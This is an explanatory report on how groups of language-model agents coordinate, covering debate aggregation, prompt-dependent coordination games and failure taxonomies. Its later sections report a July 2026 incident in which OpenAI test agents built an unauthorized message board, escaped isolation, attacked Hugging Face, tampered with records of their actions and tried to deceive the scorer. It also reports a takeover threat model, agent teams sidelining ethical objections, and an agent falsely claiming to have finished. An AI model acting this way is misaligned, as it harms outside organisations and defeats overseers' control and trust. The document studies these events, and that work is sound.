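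He and colleagues keep the debate as it is but change how the votes are counted. They trained a classifier, a small statistical program, to decide from 22 features of each 2:1 debate whether to overturn the majority. The features include how often agents changed their minds, whether the minority kept introducing new arguments, and how GPT-4o rated each side's reasoning. When the classifier overturned a majority, it was right 81.2 per cent of the time, so the group would gain about 81 right answers and lose about 19 for every 100 majorities overturned.

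The classifier must be trained on debates with known answers. He and colleagues also chose the level of caution that gave the largest gain on each benchmark, which may overstate the result. The classifier's precision could be lower on a new kind of question with no known answers.

Sakai and colleagues, whose study of 128 repeated answers was covered in the discussion of MAKER, used the reasoning text to weigh votes without any debate. Their method lets a group of answers keep more of its vote if its members agree, and passes the rest to groups with similar reasoning. This raised accuracy to 42.2 per cent, 1.5 points above the majority vote, and corrected the philosophy question that the majority had got wrong. The whole gain came from how much of its vote each group kept. Weighting the other groups by the estimated quality of their reasoning didn't raise accuracy and often lowered it.

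### Arbiters

Unlike a vote, an arbiter could in principle side with one good argument against several bad ones. He and colleagues tested this by asking a language model to read the debates and make the final decision. The model recovered more correct minority answers than the classifier did, but it also overturned so many correct majorities that the group did worse than with a plain vote. They blame blind spots that the judge shared with the debaters, but shared blind spots would tend to make the judge leave wrong majorities in place. The results suggest instead that the judge was too ready to overturn a majority.

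Elasky and Nakasako studied whether the arguments in a debate help a judge. Judges benefited from seeing a strong model's answers, but the arguments did not measurably improve their verdicts. In one coding test with GPT-5 as the debaters, the judge endorsed incorrect solutions 90 per cent of the time after reading a debate, compared with 30 per cent without a transcript.

The problem was greatest when both debaters had written faulty programs. The judge then gave the right verdict only 11 per cent of the time. In a debate, the judge compares two cases, which may make it harder to reject both.

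Judges can also favour an option because of its position, so Choi and colleagues shuffled the two chatbot replies in their helpfulness benchmark. Their centralized debates give another reason for caution. In these debates, one instance combined the replies in every round, much as an arbiter would. With both models, these groups scored lower on average than a single instance.

Some arbiters and debates may still be useful. According to The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*, debate was the strongest of the five group designs that Tran and Kiela compared on equal budgets, although a single agent usually did as well.

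### Agreement on an answer and agreement on an aim

Nearly all these tests concern conflicts of belief, on questions whose answers the researchers know. The benchmark closest to a conflict of aims is the one on chatbot replies, where the right answer is the reply that a human annotator preferred. Neither voting nor debate predicted these preferences much better than a coin flip, which would score 50 per cent. Voting scored 48.7 per cent with Qwen and 49.7 with Llama, and the best debates scored 50.7 and 54.0.

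Models debating matters of opinion may rarely change their answers. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) gave groups of two or three models 50 questions from a collection of international opinion surveys. Members changed their chosen option in only 4.1 to 5.2 per cent of turns. Instructions about tone changed how much agreement they reported, and mixing models from different developers changed what they wrote, but neither had much effect on the options they chose. The paper suggests giving members different information or tools, but leaves testing this to future work.

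Even a sincere agreement would settle only the question under discussion. In the online shop, a debate might persuade C to give up the stored exchange rates, but C's prompt would still give it a reason to argue for speed in the next decision. The debate could influence C only until the harness clears C's context.

Agents with a shared aim don't always agree either. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes a game in which each agent sees a small part of a flag and the group has to name the country. In one run, 16 agents agreed on the right country, while 64 agents split between two answers because the larger group also produced more support for a rival interpretation.

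A direct test of goal integration would give the debaters conflicting objectives and then observe their later choices. Some studies do part of this. Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026), in *When collaboration fails*, drop the usual assumption that all debaters are honest and examine adversarial persuasion. They test whether a group can resist a hostile member, not whether it can rank several legitimate aims.

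An experiment by Anthropic and the research programme MATS comes closer, although its agents worked as a team instead of holding formal debates. Infobae reports that teams of agents with different roles did ten simulated consulting tasks and two software tasks. In all 12, the teams scored higher than a single agent on the business goal and lower on ethics. In one task, a bank wanted to raise its profit margins with new loans. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because it considered this predatory lending, and scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The team devised a strategy aimed at customers in low-income areas, and scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

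Some agents raised ethical concerns, but others ignored their emails or left them out of later conversations. The team therefore pursued the bank's commercial aim more consistently than the single agent did, without resolving the conflict between the two aims. The ethical gap was much smaller with Claude Opus 4.5 than with Opus 4.1 or Sonnet 4.

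## How much coordination depends on the prompt: a guessing game and a study of failures

The instances in a debate influence one another through messages. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tested whether a group would still coordinate without messages, and whether a few sentences in the prompt would change how it coordinated.

In his game, ten instances of GPT-4.1 each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, every instance is told only whether the total was too high or too low. It sees its own past guesses but not the others', and it isn't told how many others there are. Groups of people can reliably solve this game by settling into different roles.

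### Why identical strategies fail

Suppose the target is 163. Riedl's prompts recommend guessing the midpoint of the remaining range, so ten instances that follow the advice exactly will all guess 25, then 12, 18 and 15. Next they all guess 16, which totals 160 and is too low, and then 17, which totals 170 and is too high. If each instance keeps moving by one in response to the feedback, the total will alternate between 160 and 170 indefinitely.

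Ten equal guesses always add up to a multiple of ten, so to reach 163 the instances need to react differently to the same feedback. For example, three could guess 17 while the other seven guess 16. Riedl also simulated simple agents that always take the midpoint, and their groups succeeded only when the target was divisible by the number of agents.

Randomness can break the pattern. In 7,150 preliminary games with 3 to 15 instances, Riedl varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. Raising it from 0 to 1 increased the odds of success by about 50 per cent, while each additional instance lowered them by about 8 per cent. For the main experiment, he used a temperature of 1 and groups of ten, the size that seemed hardest.

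### Three prompts and a measure of synergy

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The *plain* prompt explains the game and recommends the midpoint strategy. The *persona* prompt adds a paragraph that gives each instance a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. The *theory-of-mind* prompt, named after the ability to reason about what others think, keeps the personas and tells each instance to consider what the others might guess and adjust its own guess "to complement the group".

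Riedl measured coordination by looking for *synergy*, which is information available from several agents together but not from any one of them. Suppose eight instances have guesses that add up to 130, and the last two each choose 16 or 17 at random. The group reaches 163 only if one of them picks 16 and the other picks 17. Knowing one of these guesses leaves the chance of success at 50 per cent, but knowing both settles the outcome, so the pair provides one bit of information that neither guess provides alone.

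More generally, the information that two agents' states X₁ and X₂ provide about a target T has four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; T) = U₁ + U₂ + R + S

U₁ and U₂ are what only one of the agents provides, R is *redundancy*, which either of them provides, and S is synergy. Riedl took as X the amount by which an instance's guess lay above or below an equal share of the target, reduced to "high" or "low". For T he used the two agents' states in the next round. A second measure treats the group as a whole:

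S_group = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here V is the group's error, the difference between its total and the target. A positive value of the measure means the group's current error predicts its next error better than the individual guesses do, even with their contributions added up. A third measure is how much three agents together reveal about the group's next error.

With so few rounds per game, such measures are often above zero by chance. Riedl therefore compared each group with shuffled versions of its own data. One shuffle swaps guesses among the agents within each round, which keeps the round's total the same but removes any lasting roles. The other rearranges blocks of rounds, which breaks the link between the agents' current and later behavior. If the agents coordinate, the real data should score higher than the shuffled data.

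### What the prompts changed

The table shows results for GPT-4.1. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.

| Measure | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three agents' joint information about the next group error | none detected (p = 0.97) | none detected (p = 0.85) | positive (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴) |
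| What three agents add to the best pair | slightly positive (p = 0.03) | about zero | about zero |

Groups showed some synergy even with the plain prompt, but their guesses were of little use for predicting where the total would go next. The guesses predicted the group's next error well only with the theory-of-mind prompt. Instances also differed from one another more consistently when they had personas, and more still when the theory-of-mind instruction was added. Riedl concludes that prompts can turn an aggregate of instances into an integrated collective.

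The table supports a narrower claim, that the theory-of-mind prompt mostly made the instances move more predictably in relation to the group's total. That is closer to redundancy than to synergy. Pairwise synergy was least common under this prompt, and three agents revealed no more than the best two of them. Riedl himself describes the resulting state as robust but informationally redundant.

The effects are also modest. After Riedl removed time trends, the median group across all three prompts scored 0.073 above its shuffled data on the whole-group measure, where the group's error carries about 1 bit. Only 3.5 per cent of groups were individually significant, fewer than the 5 per cent expected by chance, although tests that pooled the groups were highly significant. Some results depend on the analysis. When Riedl sorted guesses into three bins instead of two, only the theory-of-mind groups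 showed pairwise synergy in the comparison with his simulated midpoint agents, but only the plain and persona groups showed it when he removed time trends instead.

Success rates with GPT-4.1 did not differ significantly between the prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better, and each increased the benefit of the other by about 27 per cent on a log-odds scale. Riedl estimates that the synergy the theory-of-mind prompt produced raised the success rate by 3.4 percentage points, though the margin of error just includes zero.

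He repeated the experiment with four other models and 100 groups for each prompt. The table gives the percentage of groups that succeeded.

| Model | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 14 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53 | 59 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60 | 75 | 71 |
| Qwen3 235B | 51 | 71 | 58 |

Most of these figures have a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The three larger models did better with personas than without. Adding an instruction to think about the other instances brought no consistent further gain, and three of the four models did worse with it than with personas alone. The choice of personas made no measurable difference. Personas seem to help by giving otherwise identical instances a way to differ.

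Qwen3, the only model of the five that reasons at length before answering, often got stuck. An instance that had been told 8 was too low and 9 too high would reread the instructions to look for a whole number between them, or try to guess what the other instances were assuming about it. Riedl reduced the problem by adding another sentence to the prompt, which told instances to repeat their last guess if they kept re-evaluating.

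All three prompts state the same goal, to help the group reach the mystery number, so the changes in coordination don't show that the group acquired or lost a goal. The prompts also differ in more than wording, because the theory-of-mind prompt recommends a strategy that isn't in the plain prompt. A test of prompt dependence in the strict sense would also compare several paraphrases of each prompt. Testing the theory-of-mind instruction without personas would also help, since Riedl only used it with them.

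### A paragraph that prevents deadlock

In a different game, added instructions had a much larger effect on the outcome. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) used the dining philosophers, a classic problem in computer science. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at once, every fork is taken and nobody can eat, which is called a *deadlock*.

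Five instances of Gemini 2.5 Flash played the philosophers, acting simultaneously and without messages.

| Prompt | Games that deadlocked |
|---|---|
| Lists the actions but states no goal | 100% |
| Also states the goal (default) | 90% |
| Adds advice to reason about what the others will do | 5% |
| Adds advice to wait a turn or two at random | 0% |
| Adds a rule that odd-numbered philosophers take the left fork first and even-numbered ones the right | 0% |

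The odd-even rule works because some neighbours reach for the same fork first. Only one of each pair can get it, so another fork stays free and somebody can eat. Most of the rates come from 20 games, and a result of 0 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to 16 per cent. Even so, a drop from 90 per cent to 5 per cent or less is too large to be chance.

As in Riedl's study, the prompts differ in content. Hasan and BusiReddyGari argue that the result shouldn't count as fragility, since a developer has to tell the instances the coordination rule somehow and the prompt is where such rules go. That seems right for the odd-even rule, which a person worked out and the instances only had to follow. The advice to think about the others is more interesting because it almost removed the deadlocks without supplying a rule.

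Changes to things other than the instructions also reduced deadlock. Three rounds of messages before each move eliminated it, while a single round barely reduced it. Under the default prompt, the deadlock rate fell from 90 to 10 per cent when there were ten philosophers instead of five.

Stronger models did better under the default prompt, but they still deadlocked more often than a program that chose its moves at random. GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25 per cent of games, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55 per cent and the random program in 13 per cent. Copies of one model tend to all do the same thing at once, which random players seldom do. Hasan and BusiReddyGari didn't try the other prompts on these two models, so their results don't show whether a stronger model's coordination depends less on the prompt.

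### Fourteen kinds of failure

Both games have a single obstacle, which one good instruction can address, but practical systems fail in more ways. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces (complete records of what the agents wrote and did) from seven open-source frameworks, including ChatDev and MetaGPT, whose agents play roles in a software company.

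Human experts first read 150 traces closely and drafted a list of failure types. Annotators then labelled traces separately, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. They reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, a score of agreement that discounts what would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If chance alone produced 50 per cent agreement, for example, a kappa of 0.88 would mean that the annotators agreed 94 per cent of the time. A language model labelled the full collection, and its kappa with the human labels was 0.77. The table gives each type's share of all the failures found. One trace can contain several failures.

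| Group | Failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeats steps already completed | 15.7% |
| | Doesn't recognize when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeys the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Loses part of the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Disobeys its assigned role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acts differently from its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
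| | Doesn't ask when something is unclear | 6.8% |
| | Restarts the conversation without reason | 2.2% |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholds information | 0.85% |
| Checking the work (23.5%) | Checks it incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checks it incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Ends the task too early | 6.2% |

"Misalignment" here means a breakdown in working together and doesn't imply that the agents had different goals. In one trace, a supervisor agent and a phone agent are both trying to log in to a user's account. The supervisor asks the phone agent to log in with an email address as the username. The phone agent learns from the documentation that the username must be a phone number, but doesn't tell the supervisor. It tries the email address, and the login fails. The supervisor never asks what format the username should have, and gives up after further failed attempts.

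The exact shares deserve some caution. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tools for testing multi-agent systems, found that different judge models may disagree about why the same run failed. The shares also depend on how the frameworks work. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations don't arise when each agent holds its own context. These three types make up 20.7 per cent of the failures that Cemri and colleagues counted. The models they tested are now old, though some of the same faults have persisted. Cursor's planning agent, which ran on much newer models, claimed to have finished when it hadn't.

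### What better prompts repaired

Cemri and colleagues then tried to repair ChatDev by rewriting the role prompts, for instance so that a subordinate agent could no longer end a discussion that its superior should conclude. Separately, they rearranged the agents so that they repeatedly checked the program against the task's objective. The original system solved 25.0 per cent of a set of 32 small programming tasks, compared with 34.4 per cent with the better prompts and 40.6 per cent with the new arrangement.

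With the better of the two repairs, the system still failed on 19 of the 32 tasks. Checking was one weak point. In one case, ChatDev's reviewers confirmed that the code for a chess game compiled but didn't test whether the game followed the rules of chess.

On school mathematics problems, the order was different. With GPT-4, better prompts raised the accuracy of a framework called AG2 from about 85 to about 90 per cent, while a new arrangement with a separate verifier made almost no difference. With GPT-4o, each change brought accuracy to about 89 per cent. Prompts and arrangements may also affect each other. *EvolveRouter* (2026) cites work that found that the best prompts depend on how the agents are connected, and that the best connections depend on the prompts.

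ChatDev's gains on the programming tasks amount to three and five extra programs, so luck may account for part of them. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) used customer service tasks to compare configurations of a multi-agent system that were equivalent in design. The differences between them ranged from −3 to +18 points over two sets of random draws. Both of ChatDev's gains would fit inside that range.

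Riedl's results and those of Cemri's team are compatible. Adding a sentence to the prompt can change how instances coordinate if they already have what they need and only have to use it differently, as in the guessing game. A sentence telling the phone agent to report anything that contradicted its instructions might also have made the login succeed. But somebody would have had to foresee that problem, and there are many like it. Other failures need something a prompt can't supply, such as a tool that plays the chess game and detects an illegal move. That is why Anthropic's detailed delegation rules could stop its lead agent from creating 50 subagents, but the lead agent still couldn't see what a summary had left out.

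### One agent depends on its prompt too

None of this yet shows that groups are more sensitive to wording than single models. *EvolveRouter* lists earlier findings on single models, in which changing only the format caused large swings in accuracy, and the worst of several equivalent phrasings brought performance close to random guessing. Even a model with 671 billion parameters, trained with reinforcement learning, remained highly sensitive. If a single agent's score and a group's score both vary by 20 points between paraphrases, the group's structure has not increased its sensitivity to wording.

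A fair comparison would give both the same tasks and the same set of paraphrases w, and then calculate

excess dependence = SD[G(w)] − SD[A(w)]

where G(w) is the group's success rate with wording w, A(w) is the single agent's, and SD is the standard deviation across wordings. Each wording would need many runs, or differences like those in the customer service study could pass for effects of the wording.

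A group of instances could be more or less sensitive to the prompt's wording than a single agent. Suppose a rewording lowers the accuracy of each instance from 90 to 85 per cent. A majority vote among five independent instances then loses only 1.8 points, from 99.1 to 97.3. But if the rewording lowers each instance from 55 to 45 per cent, the majority falls from 59.3 to 40.7, nearly twice the single agent's loss. Anthropic's warning about small changes to its lead agent suggests that an orchestrator may also increase this sensitivity. Coordination learned in training, as in Kimi K2.5, might reduce it, but Moonshot hasn't published a test with reworded prompts.

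Interaction can magnify small leanings. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied a game in which pairs of agents are repeatedly drawn from a population. Each agent chooses one of two words, and the pair scores points if the words match. They used each model's probabilities for the two words to simulate populations of different sizes. GPT-4o started close to neutral between "White" and "African", but as the simulated population grew, the share of runs that settled on "African" rose from 63 to 100 per cent. Four models had nearly identical individual leanings between "her" and "his", yet in populations, two of the models settled on "her" and the other two on "his".

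A population can thus be more predictable than one of its members and still behave in ways that testing that member would not reveal. Flint and colleagues varied the words and the population size but didn't paraphrase the instructions. If paraphrasing them shifted the members' probabilities slightly, a large population might switch from always choosing one word to always choosing the other, but that remains to be tested.

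Several studies from 2026 come close to this comparison, but none makes it. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) gives groups only tasks that each model can solve alone, so any shortfall comes from coordination. It also adds clauses to the prompt for each of four stages of the collaboration. The same design would work well for testing paraphrased prompts. *MAS-PromptBench* (2026) takes automatic methods for improving a single agent's prompt and applies them to groups. It measures how much the search for better prompts improves results, not how much results vary between prompts with the same meaning.

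Some evidence suggests that wording matters less than the number of parties involved. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) studied agents that serve several people at once. Changing the format of the input hardly affected how well the agents protected private information or how useful they were. When the agents had to arrange meetings, they succeeded substantially less often as the number of users grew, and the conversations took more turns. But the format tests and the meeting tests were separate, so they don't show how much rewording a prompt would change the agents' ability to coordinate.

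## Roles that agents gave themselves: the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Developers assigned the roles of Cursor's planners and Anthropic's lead agent. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents set up their own coordinators, job assignments and rules of conduct, although OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone.

OpenAI was testing how well its models can attack software. Each agent, an instance with its own context and a budget of computation, received a program with a known weakness and had to use it to retrieve hidden data called a flag. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 such tasks, and OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on it from 7 July. Some found a way to leave messages for one another. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files through a shared message board. About 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.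 In the process, agents broke out of their isolation, entered other organizations' systems without permission and tampered with some records of their own actions.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed how the group was organized from its messages and from the records of about 1,300 agents. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI systems. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Their report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own account.

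### A founder and a successor

The founder of the board was an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. It had concluded that the task was impossible because the weakness it was supposed to use could not lead to the flag. Late on 8 July it posted a request for help, and three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The founder seems not to have understood its own part in this, since it reasoned that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time.

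About ten hours after the board began, a second agent with the same task found it and asked the founder for its notes. The founder reasoned that the newcomer could take over the research because it had a much larger computing budget left, and sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The newcomer took over from the founder without a vote or any human involvement.

The successor soon noticed that too many agents were duplicating each other's work, and decided to delegate. It sent hundreds of assignments, and agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to the successor. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17 to 48 per cent.

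The successor was therefore an orchestrator at the head of a hierarchy, but it never directed the whole group. It sent roughly 20 per cent of all assignments on 9 July and about 5 per cent by 11 July, when the attack on Hugging Face dominated the board. Other agents coordinated that attack and divided it into "lanes". The successor contributed some assignments, then seemed to lose interest when the agents it had sent out found nothing useful for its own plans. The figures fit several overlapping teams whose coordinators changed from day to day, a looser arrangement than the "sprawling hierarchy" under a "new boss" that Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* describes.

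The successor had more influence over particular projects. On 9 July some agents began experiments to learn how the test's scoring program worked, but the effort soon petered out. It resumed when the successor appointed agents to lead it and told them to recruit volunteers. Early on 11 July one volunteer, with technical help from about half a dozen other agents, got a small piece of information about the scorer.

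Nobody designed this hierarchy, but delegation was not new to the agents. OpenAI says in its technical report that it trains its frontier models to start a few subagents and share work with them through an official tool. That tool was not available in this test, and the agents appear to have carried the habit over to a channel of their own.

### Rules without an enforcer

The agents developed a small vocabulary for managing shared work in their messages. They called the agent responsible for a file or a project its "owner", wrote HOLD to ask others to wait, and wrote VETO or STOP to block a proposal. Nothing on the board prevented an agent from ignoring a HOLD, whereas Cursor's harness could reject a conflicting change to the code.

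Sometimes the rules worked well. One team had agreed that only one member, B, would write to a shared location. Then B's file disappeared and B stopped answering. A teammate, D, had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. D recalled that another agent had waited before acting in a similar emergency, so it announced a countdown. No one vetoed this, and D uploaded its copy. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over.

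In another case, an agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite its HOLD. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes a complaint about an agent that kept blocking a shared queue with its programs and had ignored requests to pause. The board had no arbiter the affected agent could appeal to.

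Conventions spread when agents copied them. On 9 July one agent created a personal mailbox, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later another agent created one, apparently independently. Its peers used the mailbox, and others imitated it. On 13 July, after an agent had accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign messages cryptographically so that readers could check who had sent them. By the end of the day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages. At least one reader acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

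Agents could also easily take on authority on the board. One agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization and continued. According to OpenAI, agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed on to them.

### Why some agents gave up their own runs

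Several projects needed an agent to try something that might crash its own run or make its task impossible. The successor told some long-running agents to act as recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to volunteer. One agent that tried one of these experiments never reported back. Within ten minutes, others had declared the loss permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the experiment.

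Many volunteers thought they had little to lose. They called themselves "poisoned", meaning that they had already seen their flag by a forbidden route and expected the scorer to disqualify them for it. One agent, which still had a very large budget, hesitated to end its run early for an experiment, but others urged it on. It reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

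A simple calculation shows why such a sacrifice says little about the agent's goals. Suppose an agent still has a probability p of passing its own task and would lose that chance by volunteering. The experiment raises the chance of each of N other agents by δ, and the agent values another's success at w times its own. Volunteering is worthwhile if

w · N · δ > p

If N = 300 and δ = 0.001, the experiment is worth 0.3 extra passes. A poisoned agent with p = 0.01 should then volunteer if w is above 0.033, that is, if it values another agent's success at more than a thirtieth of its own. An agent with p = 0.5 should volunteer only if w is above 1.67. These numbers are invented, but they show that a poisoned agent needs only a slight concern for the others to volunteer.

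The agents that still had something to lose are more informative. The agent that first proposed the experiments on the scorer prepared one itself, but removed it minutes before finishing because it judged the risk to its own task too high. Other agents had already run such experiments at its suggestion. Another agent reasoned that a similar experiment would not benefit it, because its run would end before any result arrived, but decided to include it anyway. Wijk and colleagues also saw no sign that agents tried to benefit from others' work while contributing nothing.

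Social pressure also contributed. One agent promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its task, then tried to delay it by two hours. A peer told the agent that it was poisoned anyway, that the result would save hundreds of others, and that it should honour its commitment. The agent agreed, citing fairness, but the investigators could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

### Agents that refused or never joined

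Most of the tens of thousands of agents never used the board. Many presumably never found it, so their absence doesn't count as refusal. About 500 board users took no part in the attack, but some of them had stopped running before it began, so not all of them declined. Wijk and colleagues found that 533 agents were active on the board when the attack started, and that over 90 per cent of these soon joined in, some perhaps only briefly.

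A few agents refused. One called the activity malicious and stayed away, and others said the attack was clearly unethical and left the board. Some refused only certain actions. One of these kept using stolen access but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. Another agent asked the board to approve or veto its plan to write to the owner of a private dataset and ask for access. A peer vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating a person), and the agent obeyed. The board could restrain its members in such cases, but only people at OpenAI could have given the permission that the agents were asking one another for.

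Most agents that noticed a problem continued. One admitted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

### Four possible sources of unity

The agents could have acted together because they ran on the same model, faced the same test, read the same board or followed a coordinator's instructions. The evidence is most informative about the instructions. Wijk and colleagues had a language model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

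| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program under test | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

Only a quarter mentioned an assignment, and the attack had not been a priority for the successor. The investigators did not check the labels closely, but a coordinator's orders seem to explain the direction of some projects better than why agents joined.

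The shared board had a more visible effect. Before 11 July, about 20 per cent of the agents on it were working on Hugging Face. After one agent reported that it could read data from the company's servers and another confirmed this, the share rose above 90 per cent within hours. Most agents joined the work because of this news of a success. The board also let work outlast the agent that began it, as when the founder handed over its notes.

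Agents had already looked for one another before the text on this board was written. They used an earlier board in May and June, which OpenAI erased on 6 July when it rebuilt the system that held it. Agents were exchanging messages again by 8 July, a day after the tests resumed. OpenAI found that serious cases of unauthorized communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. It believes the behaviour began when models generalized from training with the official collaboration tool, and that later training reinforced it. If that is right, part of the group's unity came from training rather than from what the agents read on the board.

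The test itself also mattered. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, yet this 22 per cent supplied 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. A task from the unsolved set was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one from the rest:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Agents that were allowed more reasoning were also more likely to take part. An agent with an impossible task had a reason to look for a workaround, and a large reasoning budget gave it time to find the board.

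The agents had different programs to attack, but most faced the same obstacle, and one agent's success did not harm the others. A general method of deceiving the scorer would have helped them all, so an agent that cared only about its own task would have had good reason to support the same projects as its peers. Much of the cooperation required only parallel aims, not a single group objective.

Nearly all the participants were instances of the same model taking the same test, so the evidence can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the test. About 95 per cent were instances of an unreleased research model, and about 5 per cent were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's participation shows that agents didn't need identical weights to join, but both models come from OpenAI and may have had similar training. OpenAI has not published how many instances of each model it started, so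 outsiders can't compare the share of each that joined. Separating the two effects would require testing other developers' models on the same impossible tasks, and testing the same models on tasks they can solve.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, probably because some outside process ended their runs. All eleven agents that the investigators' software had ranked as the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that day, and activity fell sharply. This doesn't show that the group depended on its coordinators, because a large share of the ordinary participants also stopped and the attack had revealed little about the scorer.

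### A shared mistake about the scorer

Within hours of the board's creation, the agents had a way to work out the flag for any task. They did not simply submit these flags, because they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. This belief, which the founder passed on to its successor, shaped most of the large projects that followed, including the attack on Hugging Face.

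OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had. OpenAI concludes that the agents did everything else "for no improvement on evaluation score".

Hundreds of agents thus pursued a common project for days on a false premise. Their agreement was not evidence that the premise was true, because they had taken it from the same paper and from one another. The group was better at correcting predictions it could check. When one agent used very little data to predict the next wave of system restarts, the restarts didn't arrive and others quickly rejected the theory. The agents couldn't check their beliefs about the scorer in this way, because an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it couldn't report whether it had passed.

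The mistake also affects how well an observer could predict the group by treating it as one agent. An observer who assumed only that the group wanted high scores would have expected it to submit the flags on the first night, but would have predicted its behavior much better if they had also known what the agents believed about the scorer. Nobody has applied the formal test of collective agency to this incident. That would require intervening on a running group, for example by correcting the false belief and observing whether the projects stopped.

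In preliminary experiments since the incident, OpenAI's models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks when they ran with a production harness and system prompt. The behaviour depends heavily on the surrounding software and instructions, but the experiments changed both at once, so they don't show how much each one mattered. They also measured attacks rather than coordination, which leaves open whether agents would still have organized themselves.

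### What the investigators could examine

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate about events between 26 June and 13 July, but nearly all their data begins on 7 July. Their scope excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which lasted until 19 July, and how training had produced the behaviour. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report and limited them to thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

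The records cover just over 90 per cent of the activity on the board. OpenAI selected them mainly by searching for agents that had interacted with the board, so they do not allow a proper comparison with agents that had not. The investigators also could not run the main model again, because OpenAI had withdrawn it from research use.

Three people had far too much text to read, so they left most of the analysis to instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These instances made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that the summaries may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the group was. The message counts are fairly reliable, more so than the accounts of motives and teamwork.

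### Competing interpretations

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. The clearest examples are experiments that sacrificed one run to inform the others, since a lone agent cannot learn from its own shutdown. Wijk and colleagues also note that the group never found a general way to deceive the scorer, and that it is hard to say how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. OpenAI calls the group a "complex and amorphous collective" and says it was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

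Cotra has gone further in a personal essay. She had expected a few agents that had escaped separately, and was surprised by the scale of the group and by its members' willingness to help one another. She wrote that, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. On 30 August she added an explanation of how a takeover could happen. She thinks agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group running inside an AI company within six months, and that such a group could later gain control of the company and its future models. This is a judgement about where the trend leads, and Cotra acknowledges that the agents in July made little effort to hide from people.

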